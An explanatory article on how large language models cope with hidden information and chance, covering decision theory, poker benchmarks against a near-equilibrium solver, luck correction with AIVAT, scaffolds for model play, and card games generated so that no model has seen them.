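# How large language models handle hidden information and chance, and whether they are still improving

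## What hidden information and chance demand of a language model

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Software samples one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Developers increasingly use such models as agents, which means that the model's output triggers an action, such as a bet, a purchase or a reply to a customer, and the result comes back as new text. Unlike an exam question, many of these jobs require the agent to act without knowing some relevant facts, which game theorists call imperfect information. In these jobs, the same action in the same situation can also lead to different outcomes by chance, which makes the setting a stochastic environment.

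### The claim and the objection

Optimists hold that language models already cope with such conditions and get better at it with each generation. Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, supplied some of the evidence in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They rated their tasks on 16 factors of "messiness", such as whether a task involved a novel situation, a finite resource or real-time coordination. Agents did worse on messier tasks than task length alone would predict. Yet on tasks of under an hour, success rates rose by 40 percentage points between January 2023 and May 2025 in both the messier and cleaner groups, and the researchers found no plateau specific to the messier one. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, the blogger Scott Alexander judges AI forecasters to be close to top humans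 in accuracy and improving fast, though he allows that they may soon level off if humans are already near the limit of what anyone can predict.

One objection is that success in fixed, fully described tasks does not carry over to less predictable ones. In *From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents*, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2026) complain that most evaluations assume a "clean interface" with stable, stated rules, reliable tools and one explicit goal. They built a grid game that breaks those assumptions. The agent must collect three keys and leave through a door, but it sees only a five-by-five window around itself, and some of the symbols in that window are wrong. Looking beyond the window uses energy. Moves sometimes fail, and conditions change every 25 steps. Certain tiles also follow a rule the agent isn't told. If the agent's energy is high, the tile yields a key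 half the time. If its energy is low and there is a hazard next to the tile, the tile becomes a hazard too.

GPT-5.2 finished 48% of the games on a six-by-six grid and 26% on a ten-by-ten grid. Gemini 3 Pro finished 50% and 38%, and the open-weight Qwen3 finished almost none. These scores are low, but newer models have since replaced the ones tested. Each percentage is based on 50 games and has a standard error of about seven points, so some of the reported instability in the models' rankings may be noise.

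Much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing how well models perform at one point with how fast they improve. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested one generation of models at one moment, which cannot show whether the next will do better. METR measured a trend, but on tasks that averaged 3.2 out of 16 for messiness, with none above 8. Models could improve steeply on mildly messy software work and still score poorly in a hostile grid game. Settling the question requires tests with real hidden information and real chance, ideally with several generations of models taking the same test. Those results would need careful interpretation, because a flat score could reflect either a plateau in competence or a limit of the test.

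### Four sources of uncertainty

Uncertainty can come from hidden facts, chance, unknown rules or the model itself, and what helps with one often doesn't help with another.

A hidden fact is already settled, but the agent cannot see it, like the card in an opponent's hand. Evidence can narrow it down. Chance is the uncertainty that remains when no available evidence would help. AI Impacts' *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* describes a ball bouncing between three disks. An atom-sized uncertainty in the ball's position grows to the size of the disks after 12 bounces. The ball obeys simple geometry, so its path is technically a hidden fact, but nobody can measure the launch that precisely, and more thinking cannot make up for the missing precision. This kind of chance limits the score any forecaster can reach.

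Unknown rules and reward rates pose a different problem, because the agent does not know how its actions produce results and has to find out by trying. A rule remains useful once learnt, unlike knowledge of an opponent's card, which is useless after the next deal. Early experiments can therefore be worthwhile even if the agent loses a good deal of reward.

The last source is random sampling from the model's own probabilities, so the same prompt can yield a sensible action on one run and a foolish one on the next. Deng, Deng and colleagues (2025) distinguish this from randomness in the environment in *PlanU*, and observe that most planning methods for language models address only the model's randomness, by sampling several chains of reasoning or searching a tree of them. A majority vote among plans does not make an action less likely to fail, and the performance of several such methods fell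 sharply when the researchers made every action in a block-stacking task fail with 20% probability.

The seven cases in the coming sections load on these sources differently.

| Case | Main source of uncertainty | Also at work |
|---|---|---|
| Heads-up poker | Hidden facts: the opponent's cards | Chance in the deal; the need to randomise |
| Newly generated card games | Hidden facts | Chance; rules that are stated but unfamiliar |
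| Bandit problems (repeated choice among options with unknown average rewards) | Unknown reward rates | Chance in each reward |
| Games with undisclosed rules | Unknown rules | Unstated goals |
| Forecasting real events | Chance | Hidden facts that research can uncover |
| Running a shop | Chance in demand | Unknown reward rates; suppliers' hidden intentions |
| Repeated service tasks | The model's own sampling | Variable users; faulty tools |

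### Deciding with a hidden state

The standard formal treatment is the partially observable Markov decision process, which Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, brought into artificial intelligence from operations research. Fang and Ke (2025), in *Information Seeking for Robust Decision Making under Partial Observability*, use it to describe language-model agents. It has these parts:

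- a set of states *s*, the ways the world might be, of which the agent cannot see the true one;
- a set of actions *a*;
- a set of observations *o*, the evidence that the agent does receive;
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*;
- an observation rule O(o | s′, a), the probability of seeing *o* if the new state is *s′*;
- a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor that sets how much later rewards count.

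Since the state is hidden, the agent works with a belief state *b*, which assigns a probability to each possible state. After an action and an observation, Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) × Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) ÷ P(o | b, a)

The sum adjusts the old belief for the changes the action may have caused. The factor O raises the probability of states that made the observation likely and lowers that of the others. The divisor, the overall probability of that observation, makes the new probabilities add up to one. This update requires the agent to know T and O. Fang and Ke consider agents that know them only in part or not at all, which is the case of unknown rules.

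Cassandra, Kaelbling and Littman published a small example called the tiger problem in 1994. An agent faces two closed doors, one with a tiger behind it and the other with treasure. The tiger is equally likely to be behind either door. The agent can open a door or listen. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the tiger's door correctly 85% of the time. Finding the treasure earns 10 points, and finding the tiger loses 100. These numbers follow the version on R-universe, a repository of software for the statistics language R.

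Opening a door immediately has an expected value of 0.5×10 − 0.5×100 = −45. Suppose the agent listens first and hears the tiger on the left. Listening does not move the tiger, so the sum in Bayes' rule is the old belief, and the new belief in "left" is (0.85×0.5) ÷ (0.85×0.5 + 0.15×0.5) = 0.85. Opening the door on the right is now worth 0.85×10 − 0.15×100 = −6.5. The value is still negative at 85% confidence because the penalty for the tiger is ten times the reward for the treasure. The break-even belief is 10/11, about 0.91. If a second sound also comes from the left, the belief rises to 0.7225 ÷ (0.7225 + 0.0225), about 0.97, and opening the door on the right is worth about +6.7. If the second sound comes from the right, the belief returns to 0.5.

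So the agent needs a rule for when to stop listening. The table shows the undiscounted value of one round if the agent listens until the sounds from one side outnumber those from the other by a fixed margin.

| Lead required | Belief when opening | Value of opening | Average listens | Net value of the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −45.0 | 0 | −45.0 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 | 1.0 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 0.970 | +6.7 | 2.7 | +4.0 |
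| 3 | 0.995 | +9.4 | 4.2 | +5.2 |
| 4 | 0.999 | +9.9 | 5.7 | +4.2 |

It is best to open at a lead of three. An agent that compares only immediate rewards would open at a lead of two, where the expected reward is 6.7 for opening and −1 for listening. To see that listening again is worthwhile, it has to consider how another sound might change its decision. Once the lead reaches three, listening again loses more reward than it is expected to save by reducing the risk.

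Nobody programs a language model to run this calculation, but good play does, in a certain sense, require something like it. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) proves that if an agent performs almost optimally over a sufficiently general range of goals, an outsider can approximately reconstruct the agent's environment just by querying the agent. This holds even when the agent sees only part of the state and randomises its actions. The theorem gives no reason to think that any particular language model performs that well.

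### Good decisions with bad outcomes

A single round gives almost no evidence of which agent plays better. An agent that waits for a lead of two still meets the tiger in about 3 rounds out of 100, and then loses 100 points despite having decided sensibly. An agent that opens a door at random finds the treasure half the time, and in those rounds it outscores every careful agent because it loses no points for listening.

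The rules "lead of two" and "lead of three" differ by about 1.2 points a round. An experimenter who looks only at raw scores needs about 1,250 rounds of each for that gap to reach twice its standard error. An experimenter who knows the odds can credit each opening with its expected value at that moment (+6.7 for a lead of two, +9.4 for a lead of three) instead of the +10 or −100 that followed. Then only the number of listens varies, and about 17 rounds of each are enough. Poker evaluations use more elaborate corrections based on the same principle.

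This correction isn't possible for real events, because nobody knows the true odds of, say, an election. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander gives the example of the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal forecasting contest of about fifty questions. Only two of the humans who made the top ten in spring were also in the top ten in the interim summer standings.

### The skills involved

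An agent that does badly under uncertainty may be failing at any of several things, and the total score seldom reveals which.

The most basic demand is keeping track of the state of the game. In *ChatGPT is shockingly bad at poker*, the forecaster and poker player Nate Silver had ChatGPT simulate a poker hand and found that it could not reliably track the players' chip stacks. It sometimes deducted chips for bets that came later in the hand. Both the result and the model are old, but an agent with the wrong chip count has made a mistake before it considers any probabilities.

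Belief updating is harder to observe, since a model's stated beliefs need not match what it computes. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models play simple games against opponents with hidden strategies, cards or roles. They trained linear probes (simple statistical read-outs of a network's internal activity) to predict the hidden information. In four of five comparisons, the probe was more accurate than the answer the model gave when asked. Over repeated play, the internal estimates drifted away from Bayes' rule. By round 10 of the simplest games, the correlation between actual and correct updates had fallen below half its starting value, and the updates had become too small. The models had 20 to 70 billion parameters, well short of frontier scale. Probes cannot be used on closed models such as GPT-5, which do not give access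 to their internal activity.

A model with a sound belief still has to act on it. In about 95% of the repeated games, the best reply to the probe's estimate would have earned more than the model's own play. The experimenters trained the probe on the right answers, so it could have extracted information the model never used. That matters little for this result, because the hidden quantity was how often the opponent chose each of two actions, and the prompt contained the record of past choices. The models also failed to play the best reply to the probabilities they had stated themselves.

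Seeking information means giving something up to get evidence before committing, as the listener at the door does. Fang and Ke tested this with a simulated robot arm whose controller added a constant offset to every command. With GPT-4o, the best existing planning methods solved every task without the offset and 12% with it. When they prompted the model to make test moves before planning, GPT-4o reached 22%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had solved at most 6% with the existing methods, reached 80%. Both models are long out of date, but Gemini could evidently use the evidence once it had it, and it did not seek it under the older methods. Bandit problems test information seeking more or less in isolation.

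The model must also weigh risk. In decision theory, an agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each action, and takes the action with the highest total. Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *DeLLMa*, found that models did this poorly when asked directly. They wrote a scaffold, meaning software around the model, that made it list the unknowns, attach probabilities and rank outcomes before the software computed the choice. Accuracy rose by up to 40%. Deng and colleagues use a much smaller test, in which one stock earns 0.9 for certain and another earns 1 with 60% probability and otherwise nothing. The second stock earns only 0.6 on average, but an agent that considers only the best case will buy it.

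Against an opponent who watches, the agent must also randomise, because the opponent can exploit any habit. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs*, had models play a guard who inspects one of four servers, while an attacker who has observed the guard's habits picks the server inspected least. Inspecting each server with equal probability limits the attacker to 75% success, and no policy does better. Although the prompt specified equal probabilities, Gemini 3 Flash chose so unevenly over 1,024 separate calls that an attacker would succeed 96.6% of the time. The figure for the later Gemini 3.5 Flash was 99.9%, so the newer model was no better at this skill. Among smaller open models, versions with only the initial training on text chose much more evenly than the finished versions, which suggests that the later stages of training make the bias worse. A scaffold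 can correct much of this by supplying a random number, which strong models usually convert into a correct draw, though they begin to fail as the required conversion grows more complex.

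## Heads-up poker against a near-perfect opponent

Skill at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em is unusually easy to measure because some poker programs now play close to perfectly and can serve as a fixed opponent.

Each player receives two private cards. One player must put in a bet called the small blind, and the other must put in twice as much, the big blind. They swap roles after every hand. After a first round of betting, three shared cards are dealt face up, followed by a fourth and then a fifth, with a round of betting after each step. A player can fold and give up the pot, match the opponent's bet, or raise. The game is called "no-limit" because a player can raise by any amount up to everything they have. If nobody folds, the better five-card hand, made from private and shared cards, takes the pot. Researchers express results in big blinds won or lost per hundred hands, written bb/100.

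### Two kinds of mistake

A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. In rock-paper-scissors, the equilibrium strategy is to pick each option at random with equal probability. Against someone who plays that way, every strategy earns zero on average, even always throwing rock. But an observant opponent would switch to paper and win every round. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026), in *GTO Wizard Benchmark*, call this kind of error a frequency mistake: the player takes an action that belongs to equilibrium play, but takes it too often or too rarely. A value mistake is an action that equilibrium play never includes, and it loses money on average even against an equilibrium player who doesn't adapt. Rock-paper-scissors has no value mistakes, but poker has many, the most obvious being to fold a hand that cannot lose.

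A frequency mistake in poker, such as calling too often, may lose nothing until the opponent adapts to it. Suppose the pot holds 100 chips on the last round, the opponent bets 100, and the player's hand beats only a bluff. Calling gains 200 if the bet is a bluff and loses 100 otherwise. If a third of the opponent's bets are bluffs, calling is worth ⅓ × 200 − ⅔ × 100 = 0, the same as folding, so the player loses nothing to this opponent by always calling or always folding. But an opponent who notices that the player always calls can stop bluffing, and then every call loses 100. If the player always folds, the opponent can bluff every time and take the pot. Calling half the time is the only strategy that keeps the opponent from gaining by either change.

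A strategy's exploitability is the amount that the best possible reply would win from it. An equilibrium opponent that never adapts gains only from value mistakes, where a player chooses an action with a lower expected value than another available one. A player can therefore lose little to it and still be highly exploitable.

### A fixed opponent and a correction for luck

Provost and colleagues work for GTO Wizard, a company that sells poker training software, and their benchmark tests language models against the company's program, GTO Wizard AI. ("GTO" stands for "game-theory optimal".) The program trained by playing hundreds of millions of hands against itself and computes its strategy during play, so it plays close to equilibrium. In 2022 it beat Slumbot, the winner of the last Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2018, by 19.4 ± 4.1 big blinds per 100 hands over 150,000 hands. Strong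 professionals win around 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

In the March 2026 results, each model played 5,000 hands, and both players started every hand with 200 big blinds. The model received its cards, the stacks and the betting history as text, and the prompt described its opponent as a solver approximating a Nash equilibrium. The model replied with a sentence or two of reasoning, an action and an amount. It had no calculator or other tools.

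Five thousand hands are far too few for raw winnings to measure skill reliably. GPT-5.4 won 29 bb/100 from GTO Wizard AI, and Claude Opus 4.6 won 21. The study therefore used AIVAT, a correction for luck that Neil Burch and colleagues published in 2016. Like the expected-value scoring in the tiger problem, it credits a player with what a situation was worth on average instead of the actual result. The calculation for GPT-5.4 is as follows.

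| Step | Adjustment (bb/100) | GPT-5.4's result (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| Chips actually won | | +29.1 |
| Average over every hand the opponent could have held | −23.5 | +5.5 |
| Subtract luck in the cards | −9.6 | −4.1 |
| Subtract luck in the opponent's random choices | −13.8 | −17.8 |

The software can do this averaging because it has access to GTO Wizard AI's strategy. It uses GTO Wizard AI's betting in a hand to work out how likely GTO Wizard AI was to hold each possible pair of private cards. It then averages GPT-5.4's result over all of those pairs, so GPT-5.4 gains nothing from having faced a weak hand.

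To correct for luck in the cards, the software estimates the value of GPT-5.4's position after each new card, compares it with the average value over all the cards that could have come, and subtracts the difference from GPT-5.4's result. If the position was worth 3 big blinds on average and a lucky card raised it to 10, the software subtracts 7. It corrects for the opponent's random choices in the same way. If GTO Wizard AI bluffs with a certain hand 30% of the time and happens not to bluff this time, the software removes whatever GPT-5.4 gained or lost from that.

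Each correction averages out to zero over many hands, because it compares what happened with the average of what could have happened. AIVAT therefore favours neither player, and inaccurate value estimates only leave more luck in the score. AIVAT doesn't correct for GPT-5.4's own choices, because the benchmark is meant to measure them. Provost and colleagues report that AIVAT cuts the standard deviation to a third, so they need about a tenth of the hands for the same precision.

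### From worse than folding to a moderate loss

| Player | Luck-adjusted result (bb/100) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 |
| Always fold | −64.6 | 1.7 |
| GPT-4o | −64.9 or −60.9 | 7.6 |
| Grok 4 | −60.0 | 7.7 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | −57.5 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −39.2 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −30.1 | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −22.3 | 5.1 |
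| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | −17.8 | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.3 | −16.0 | 3.0 |

The standard errors come from the paper's appendix. The ± figures in its main results are inconsistent. Those for GPT-5.3 (±3.0) and GPT-5.4 (±3.7) are one standard error, whereas those for Claude Opus 4.6 (±8.6), Gemini 2.5 Pro (±9.6), GPT-4o (±15) and GPT-4 (±25.6) are about two standard errors. Taken at face value, they make the Claude result look more than twice as uncertain as the GPT-5.4 one. The paper also gives two scores for GPT-4o. The components of its AIVAT calculation add up to about −60.8, so −60.9 is probably correct.

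GPT-4 would have lost less than half as much by folding every hand. GPT-4o played about as well as an agent that always folds. GPT-5.3 came less than three years after GPT-4 and lost about an eighth as much. This is strong evidence of improvement, since every model faced the same kind of opponent under the same rules. The gaps among the top four models are small compared with the standard errors, so GPT-5.4's finish behind the older GPT-5.3 is little evidence that it plays worse.

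Much of the gain seems to depend on the long reasoning that newer models write before they act. GPT-5.4 lost 57.5 bb/100 with reasoning off, which is statistically indistinguishable from GPT-4o's result, and 17.8 bb/100 with reasoning at its highest setting. At that setting, the 5,000 hands took 636 hours of computing and cost $1,915, compared with 7 hours and $34 for GPT-4o. But long reasoning does not guarantee good play. Grok 4 ran for 315 hours at its high setting and did about as well as the agent that always folds.

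Provost and colleagues write that models are "progressing toward the level of human professional play", but no human played in this benchmark. The professionals' 5 bb/100 comes from games against other people, so it doesn't show how much a professional would lose to GTO Wizard AI over 5,000 hands.

### Where the losses come from

Some of the losses begin with misread cards. GPT-5.3 misread about 2% of its hands, typically mistaking two cards of different suits for two of the same suit, or the reverse. The error usually arose when the model first saw its cards and persisted through the hand. Provost and colleagues found such errors in every model they tested, and the older models made worse ones. GPT-4 announced five of a kind with three fives on the board and expected the hand to end in a draw. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a hand in which Claude Opus 4.6 said it had a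 king and a queen with no pair, when it held a seven and a four and there were two more fours on the board.

Yet misreading cannot be the main problem for the best models. GPT-5.3 lost 0.16 big blinds per hand. If misreading 2% of hands accounted for all of that, the model would have to lose an extra 8 big blinds on each misread hand. Confusing suits is unlikely to lose that much, because suits matter mainly when a flush is possible.

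Dai, Lin and colleagues looked for the causes in the models' written reasoning in *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (ICLR, 2026). They used two simpler games, Leduc hold'em, which has only six cards, and limit hold'em, which has the full deck but fixed bet sizes. The models played 100 games against each of several conventional programs. Half of these games repeated earlier deals with the seats swapped, so that both sides played the same cards.

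The models had three recurring flaws. They relied on rules of thumb where a professional would compare ranges of hands and odds. They also got facts wrong. GPT-4o, for example, called a king and a ten weak and preferred to fold, although the hand had about a 60% chance of winning. Finally, their actions sometimes contradicted their reasoning, as when the small open model Qwen2.5-3B raised with a ten and a three after correctly concluding that it should fold.

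To see how common the flaws were, Dai and colleagues had GPT-4.1-mini score 20 samples of each model's reasoning from 0 to 2 on game-theoretic reasoning, factual accuracy, and consistency between reasoning and action. In Leduc hold'em, OpenAI's o4-mini got 1.80, 1.56 and 1.85, while Qwen2.5-3B got 0.53, 0.18 and 1.53. Every model did best on consistency in both games, so acting against their own reasoning was the mildest flaw, though the most striking. The evidence is limited because 20 samples are few, the judge was one of the models tested, and all the models are now old. Still, the low factual scores fit the misread hands in the newer benchmark.

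The models also fail to mix their play. When the opponent makes the standard opening raise, GPT-5.3 re-raises with only its very best hands and calls with almost all the rest. Each choice may be reasonable for the cards it holds, but the pattern means that a re-raise reveals a strong hand, and a sensible opponent can fold. An equilibrium player also re-raises with some weaker hands, and varies what it does with the same cards. Provost and colleagues suspect that language models look for the most profitable action with the hand they hold and ignore the other hands they could have held. Gu and colleagues found that models were biased when they had to choose servers at random. That bias would also make it hard for a model trying to re-raise 30% of the time to do so.

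GTO Wizard AI does not adapt to its opponents, so it never exploits this predictability, and the benchmark scores are only lower bounds on exploitability. The agent that always folds, for example, loses 64.6 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI, which sometimes folds first and gives up the small blind. It would lose 75 bb/100 to an opponent that raised every hand, because it would give up half a big blind in one hand and a whole one in the next. Provost and colleagues consider the language models "likely highly exploitable" but have not measured by how much.

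### Giving the model a solver

Dai and colleagues first tried to fix the flaws through training. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model, to imitate about 5,000 examples whose actions came from an equilibrium solver. The solver uses counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), in which a program plays itself repeatedly and shifts towards the actions that would have done better. In two-player games such as poker, its average strategy approaches a Nash equilibrium. They then used reinforcement learning, rewarding each action based on the solver's assessment.

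The model's score for game-theoretic reasoning in Leduc hold'em rose from 0.95 to 1.93, higher than o4-mini's, but its factual score rose only from 0.86 to 1.06. Its writing had come to resemble a professional's much more than its calculations had. It still lost 34 chips to the solver over 100 games, compared with 68.5 before.

They then built ToolPoker, in which the same base model learns to query a solver during the game. The solver returns a recommended action, the chance of winning and the opponent's likely hands. In limit hold'em, the model's loss to an equilibrium-seeking program fell from 101 chips to 5, and it now beat the three weaker programs by about 60 chips each. In Leduc hold'em, it lost 3 chips to the solver. The researchers attribute these small losses to occasional errors in calling the tool, though a loss of 3 or 5 chips over 100 games could easily be luck. The model's reasoning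 also came close to full marks on all three counts. Because the solver supplies the actions, ToolPoker is good evidence that a small model can learn to consult a solver, but hardly any evidence about the model's own judgement.

### Giving the model a rulebook

Li and colleagues tried an approach between letting the model play unaided and giving it a solver. Their scaffold, PokerSkill, surrounds the model with rules written by expert players, some of whom had competed at high stakes. The players drew on their study of solvers when writing the rules, so the paper's term "solver-free" means only that the system doesn't consult a solver during play.

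At each decision, ordinary software first describes the model's hand, how dangerous the shared cards are, the betting so far and how much money remains relative to the pot. This removes the risk of misreading the cards. The software then retrieves matching advice from a library covering about 60 betting sequences and 23 classes of hand. Before the shared cards appear, it retrieves a table of the recommended action for each starting hand.

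For later rounds the experts gave every hand an "attack budget" for betting and a "defence budget" for calling. Each bet uses up some of the budget according to its size:

remaining budget = starting budget − sum of the weights of the bets so far

The highest available pair with the best side card starts with an attack budget of 3 in an ordinary pot. A bet of about three-quarters of the pot has a weight of 1, so the hand can support roughly three such bets, or fewer if the shared cards make a straight or flush possible. The software uses the remaining budget and the situation to draw up a short list of acceptable actions. The model picks one, and a final check makes sure it is legal.

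In one complete hand included in the paper, the human rules determined most of GPT-5.5's decisions. GPT-5.5 held the five and four of clubs, for which the table of starting hands specified a re-raise. The first shared cards were a seven, a six and a jack, which left GPT-5.5 one card short of a straight, and the software listed a single option, a bet of a quarter of the pot. When another six came, the only option was to check, meaning to pass without betting. The last card, a nine, did not complete the straight. GPT-5.5 then had its first real choice, between a large bluff, a small bet and a check, and it bluffed with three-quarters of the pot.

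Li and colleagues ran each configuration for at least 5,000 hands against GTO Wizard AI, again using AIVAT. The default-prompt score for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the original benchmark.

| Player | Default prompt (bb/100) | With PokerSkill (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
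| Rules alone, no language model | | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

For the last row, the software took the first action on its list every time. It lost exactly as much as GPT-5.5 did without help. It is impressive that GPT-5.5 matched a detailed expert system with only a general instruction to play poker. But the result also weakens the idea that PokerSkill merely brings out what the model already knows, because following the rules alone is enough to play competently.

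GPT-5.5 with the rules does better than either alone, so the model's choices among the listed actions must be helping. The evidence is weaker for Claude Opus 4.7. Li and colleagues describe the ± values as one standard error in one place and a 95% interval in another, but Opus 4.7 with the rules is not clearly better than the rules alone under either definition.

They explain the improvement by a "decision-binding problem", in which models know the principles of poker but fail to pick the one that should govern a decision. The results fit simpler explanations equally well, since the scaffold also reads the cards correctly, supplies knowledge from solver study and removes bad options before the model sees them. Separating these effects would require further tests, such as giving the model correct card descriptions but no strategic advice.

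### What the comparison with Slumbot leaves open

Slumbot, a serious poker program that computed its strategy in advance with CFR on a simplified version of the game, lost 19.4 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI. All three models lost less than that with PokerSkill, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 also lost less without it. Li and colleagues conclude that language models can now compete with systems that took millions of hours of computing, but concede that the comparison is indirect.

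The results are hard to compare because Slumbot played GTO Wizard AI in 2022 and PokerSkill played it in 2026, and GTO Wizard says it keeps improving its program. More fundamentally, a smaller loss to one opponent does not show lower exploitability. A rock-paper-scissors player who always throws rock breaks even against equilibrium play but would lose every round to an opponent who noticed the pattern. Similarly, a language model could make fewer value mistakes than Slumbot but be much easier to exploit because it fails to mix its actions. Testing this would require opponents that study each player and adapt. A direct match between PokerSkill and Slumbot would at least show which beats the other, but Li and colleagues tested PokerSkill only against GTO Wizard AI.

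GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 appear to be the newest models with published results on this benchmark, and their developers have both released stronger models since. In June 2026, GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* still carried the line "None have won." It includes a column for the version of GTO Wizard AI that each entrant faced, which will matter if the opponent improves along with the models.

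### Why tournaments among models give only ranks

Several organisers have had language models play poker against one another. Google's *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (2026) announced a heads-up tournament on its Kaggle platform, with the final ranking due in February. For Vals AI's *Poker Agent*, 17 models played 20,000 hands at a ten-seat table. SweetSoftPillow's *AI Poker Tournament Results* reports that nine models started the PokerBattle tournament with $100,000 each and played 3,799 hands, and that OpenAI's o3 finished first with a profit of $36,691. For Kumar, Nguyen and colleagues' *Husky Hold'em Benchmark*, models wrote poker programs that competed with each other, and Claude 4 Sonnet came top.

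Such events can show which entrants did best against that field, but not whether models in general have improved, because every chip one player wins comes from another. If all the models improved by the same amount, the standings and winnings could stay the same.

The size of a win depends heavily on the weakest entrants. In PokerBattle, Llama 4 lost its entire $100,000, and the top three won $99,128 combined. The totals are also raw winnings, with no adjustment for luck. Only $3,050 separated o3 from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while AIVAT, which adjusts for luck, moved GPT-5.4's result by 47 bb/100 over a larger number of hands.

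Even a perfectly reliable ranking would not necessarily put the soundest player first. An equilibrium player of rock-paper-scissors breaks even against everyone, so in a tournament with someone who always threw rock, it would finish behind anyone who noticed and threw paper. The gap between relative and absolute strength can also be very large in poker. In *LLM Poker Arena*, Ohanian ran 1,000-hand matches among six models, and GPT-5.2 won 143 bb/100. Its successor, GPT-5.3, lost 16 bb/100 to GTO Wizard AI.

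## Card games generated so that no model has seen them

Language models learn from text that includes decades of writing about poker, so a model that folds a weak hand may have reasoned its way to the decision or may be repeating a strategy guide. Testing models on newly invented games largely rules out the second explanation.

### How much memory can explain

Memorization clearly affects scores in some games. *lmgame-Bench* (2025) includes Ace Attorney, a courtroom video game with a fixed script. Models that produced text closer to the script scored higher, and this pattern disappeared only after the researchers changed the prompts.

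Familiarity seems to matter in chess too. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, asked models for the best move in 1,500 positions. A third were openings that occur at least 1,000 times in a database of master games. Another third came from ten random moves by each side, and the rest from scattering pieces over the board at random. The rules are the same in all three, yet Gemini 3 Flash, at its lowest reasoning setting, proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the openings, 8.2% of the randomly played positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. GPT-5 improved on all three kinds of position when it reasoned for longer, but it still lost about 3 pawns' worth of advantage per move in the scattered positions, compared with 0.1 in the openings. The illegal moves are better evidence that familiarity matters, because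 GPT-5's larger losses may only mean that scattered positions are harder to play well.

Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, found less dependence on memory. They disguised tic-tac-toe as a game in which players take turns claiming numbers, and the first to hold three with a given total wins. The numbers fit a three-by-three square in which every row, column and diagonal has that total, so the two games are equivalent. In one version, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose an optimal move 99% of the time, compared with 96% in ordinary tic-tac-toe, although it named the original game in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries. Two other small models, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS 120B, did worse than in ordinary tic-tac-toe, by 10 and 12 percentage points. Disguising a game doesn't make it new, though, because a model may still recognize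 it. In an easier version, GPT-5 nano named tic-tac-toe in 93% of its summaries and could then use whatever it remembered about the game.

In *GameBench*, Costarelli, Allen and colleagues (2024) chose obscure games instead, excluding any with a published strategy guide or a dedicated strategy forum. This works only until someone writes about the games. In *Measuring General Intelligence*, Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025) had a language model invent and code games, then trained programs through self-play to serve as opponents. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet won 7–9% of their games against these programs, while early reasoning models such as o1 won 31–36%.

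### A generator built from parts

In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generate new games with ordinary software, which gives them more control over difficulty. Their system, GenStrat, builds two-player card games in which every chip one player wins comes from the other. It starts with a random sequence of phases, such as betting, an auction or a round of simultaneous choices. It then randomly chooses the deck, hand size, betting order, opportunities to see hidden cards, and scoring. Some phases occur only if a condition holds, for example if a player has a pair. Each part comes with its own English description, and the software joins these into a rulebook.

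Random combinations often make bad games, so GenStrat plays each one with random moves and rejects it if it takes too long, strongly favours one seat or contains rules that almost never apply. Of 12,351 candidates, 2,000 passed. GenStrat then selected 50 that differed from one another as much as possible. Small poker games belong to the same family, so a model can still apply what it knows about bluffing or odds, but it cannot have memorised the solution.

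Each game is named after its seed, the integer that fixes the random draws. Game 4643 uses eight cards, the ten, jack, queen and king of clubs and hearts. Alice and Bob each start with 10 chips, put 3 into the pot and receive three cards. The higher total wins. Tens, jacks and queens count 10, 11 and 12, and a pair of jacks adds 3. A king counts 13 but loses 3, so it is worth the same as a ten, and a player who relies on poker instincts will overvalue it.

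The deal also assigns secret roles that let their holders see a random card in the opponent's hand. Alice gets such a role only if her cards are all of one suit, which happens in 14% of deals. Bob gets one if he has at least two clubs or three hearts, which happens in 57%.

In the first round of betting, a player can stake any amount up to the 7 chips remaining. If one player bets 4 or more and the other calls, the betting ends. After a smaller bet, or none, there is a second round. Each player may first look at an opponent's card, with a 50% chance of having to pay a chip. Each then draws one of the two cards left in the deck, and they bet again with the stake fixed at 1 chip.

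The draw empties the deck and leaves each player with four of the eight cards, so each can work out the other's hand. Paying for a look just before the draw is therefore pointless. The size of the first bet also matters, though less obviously, because a large bet can settle the betting while the hands are still secret, while a small one leads to a round in which both players know every card.

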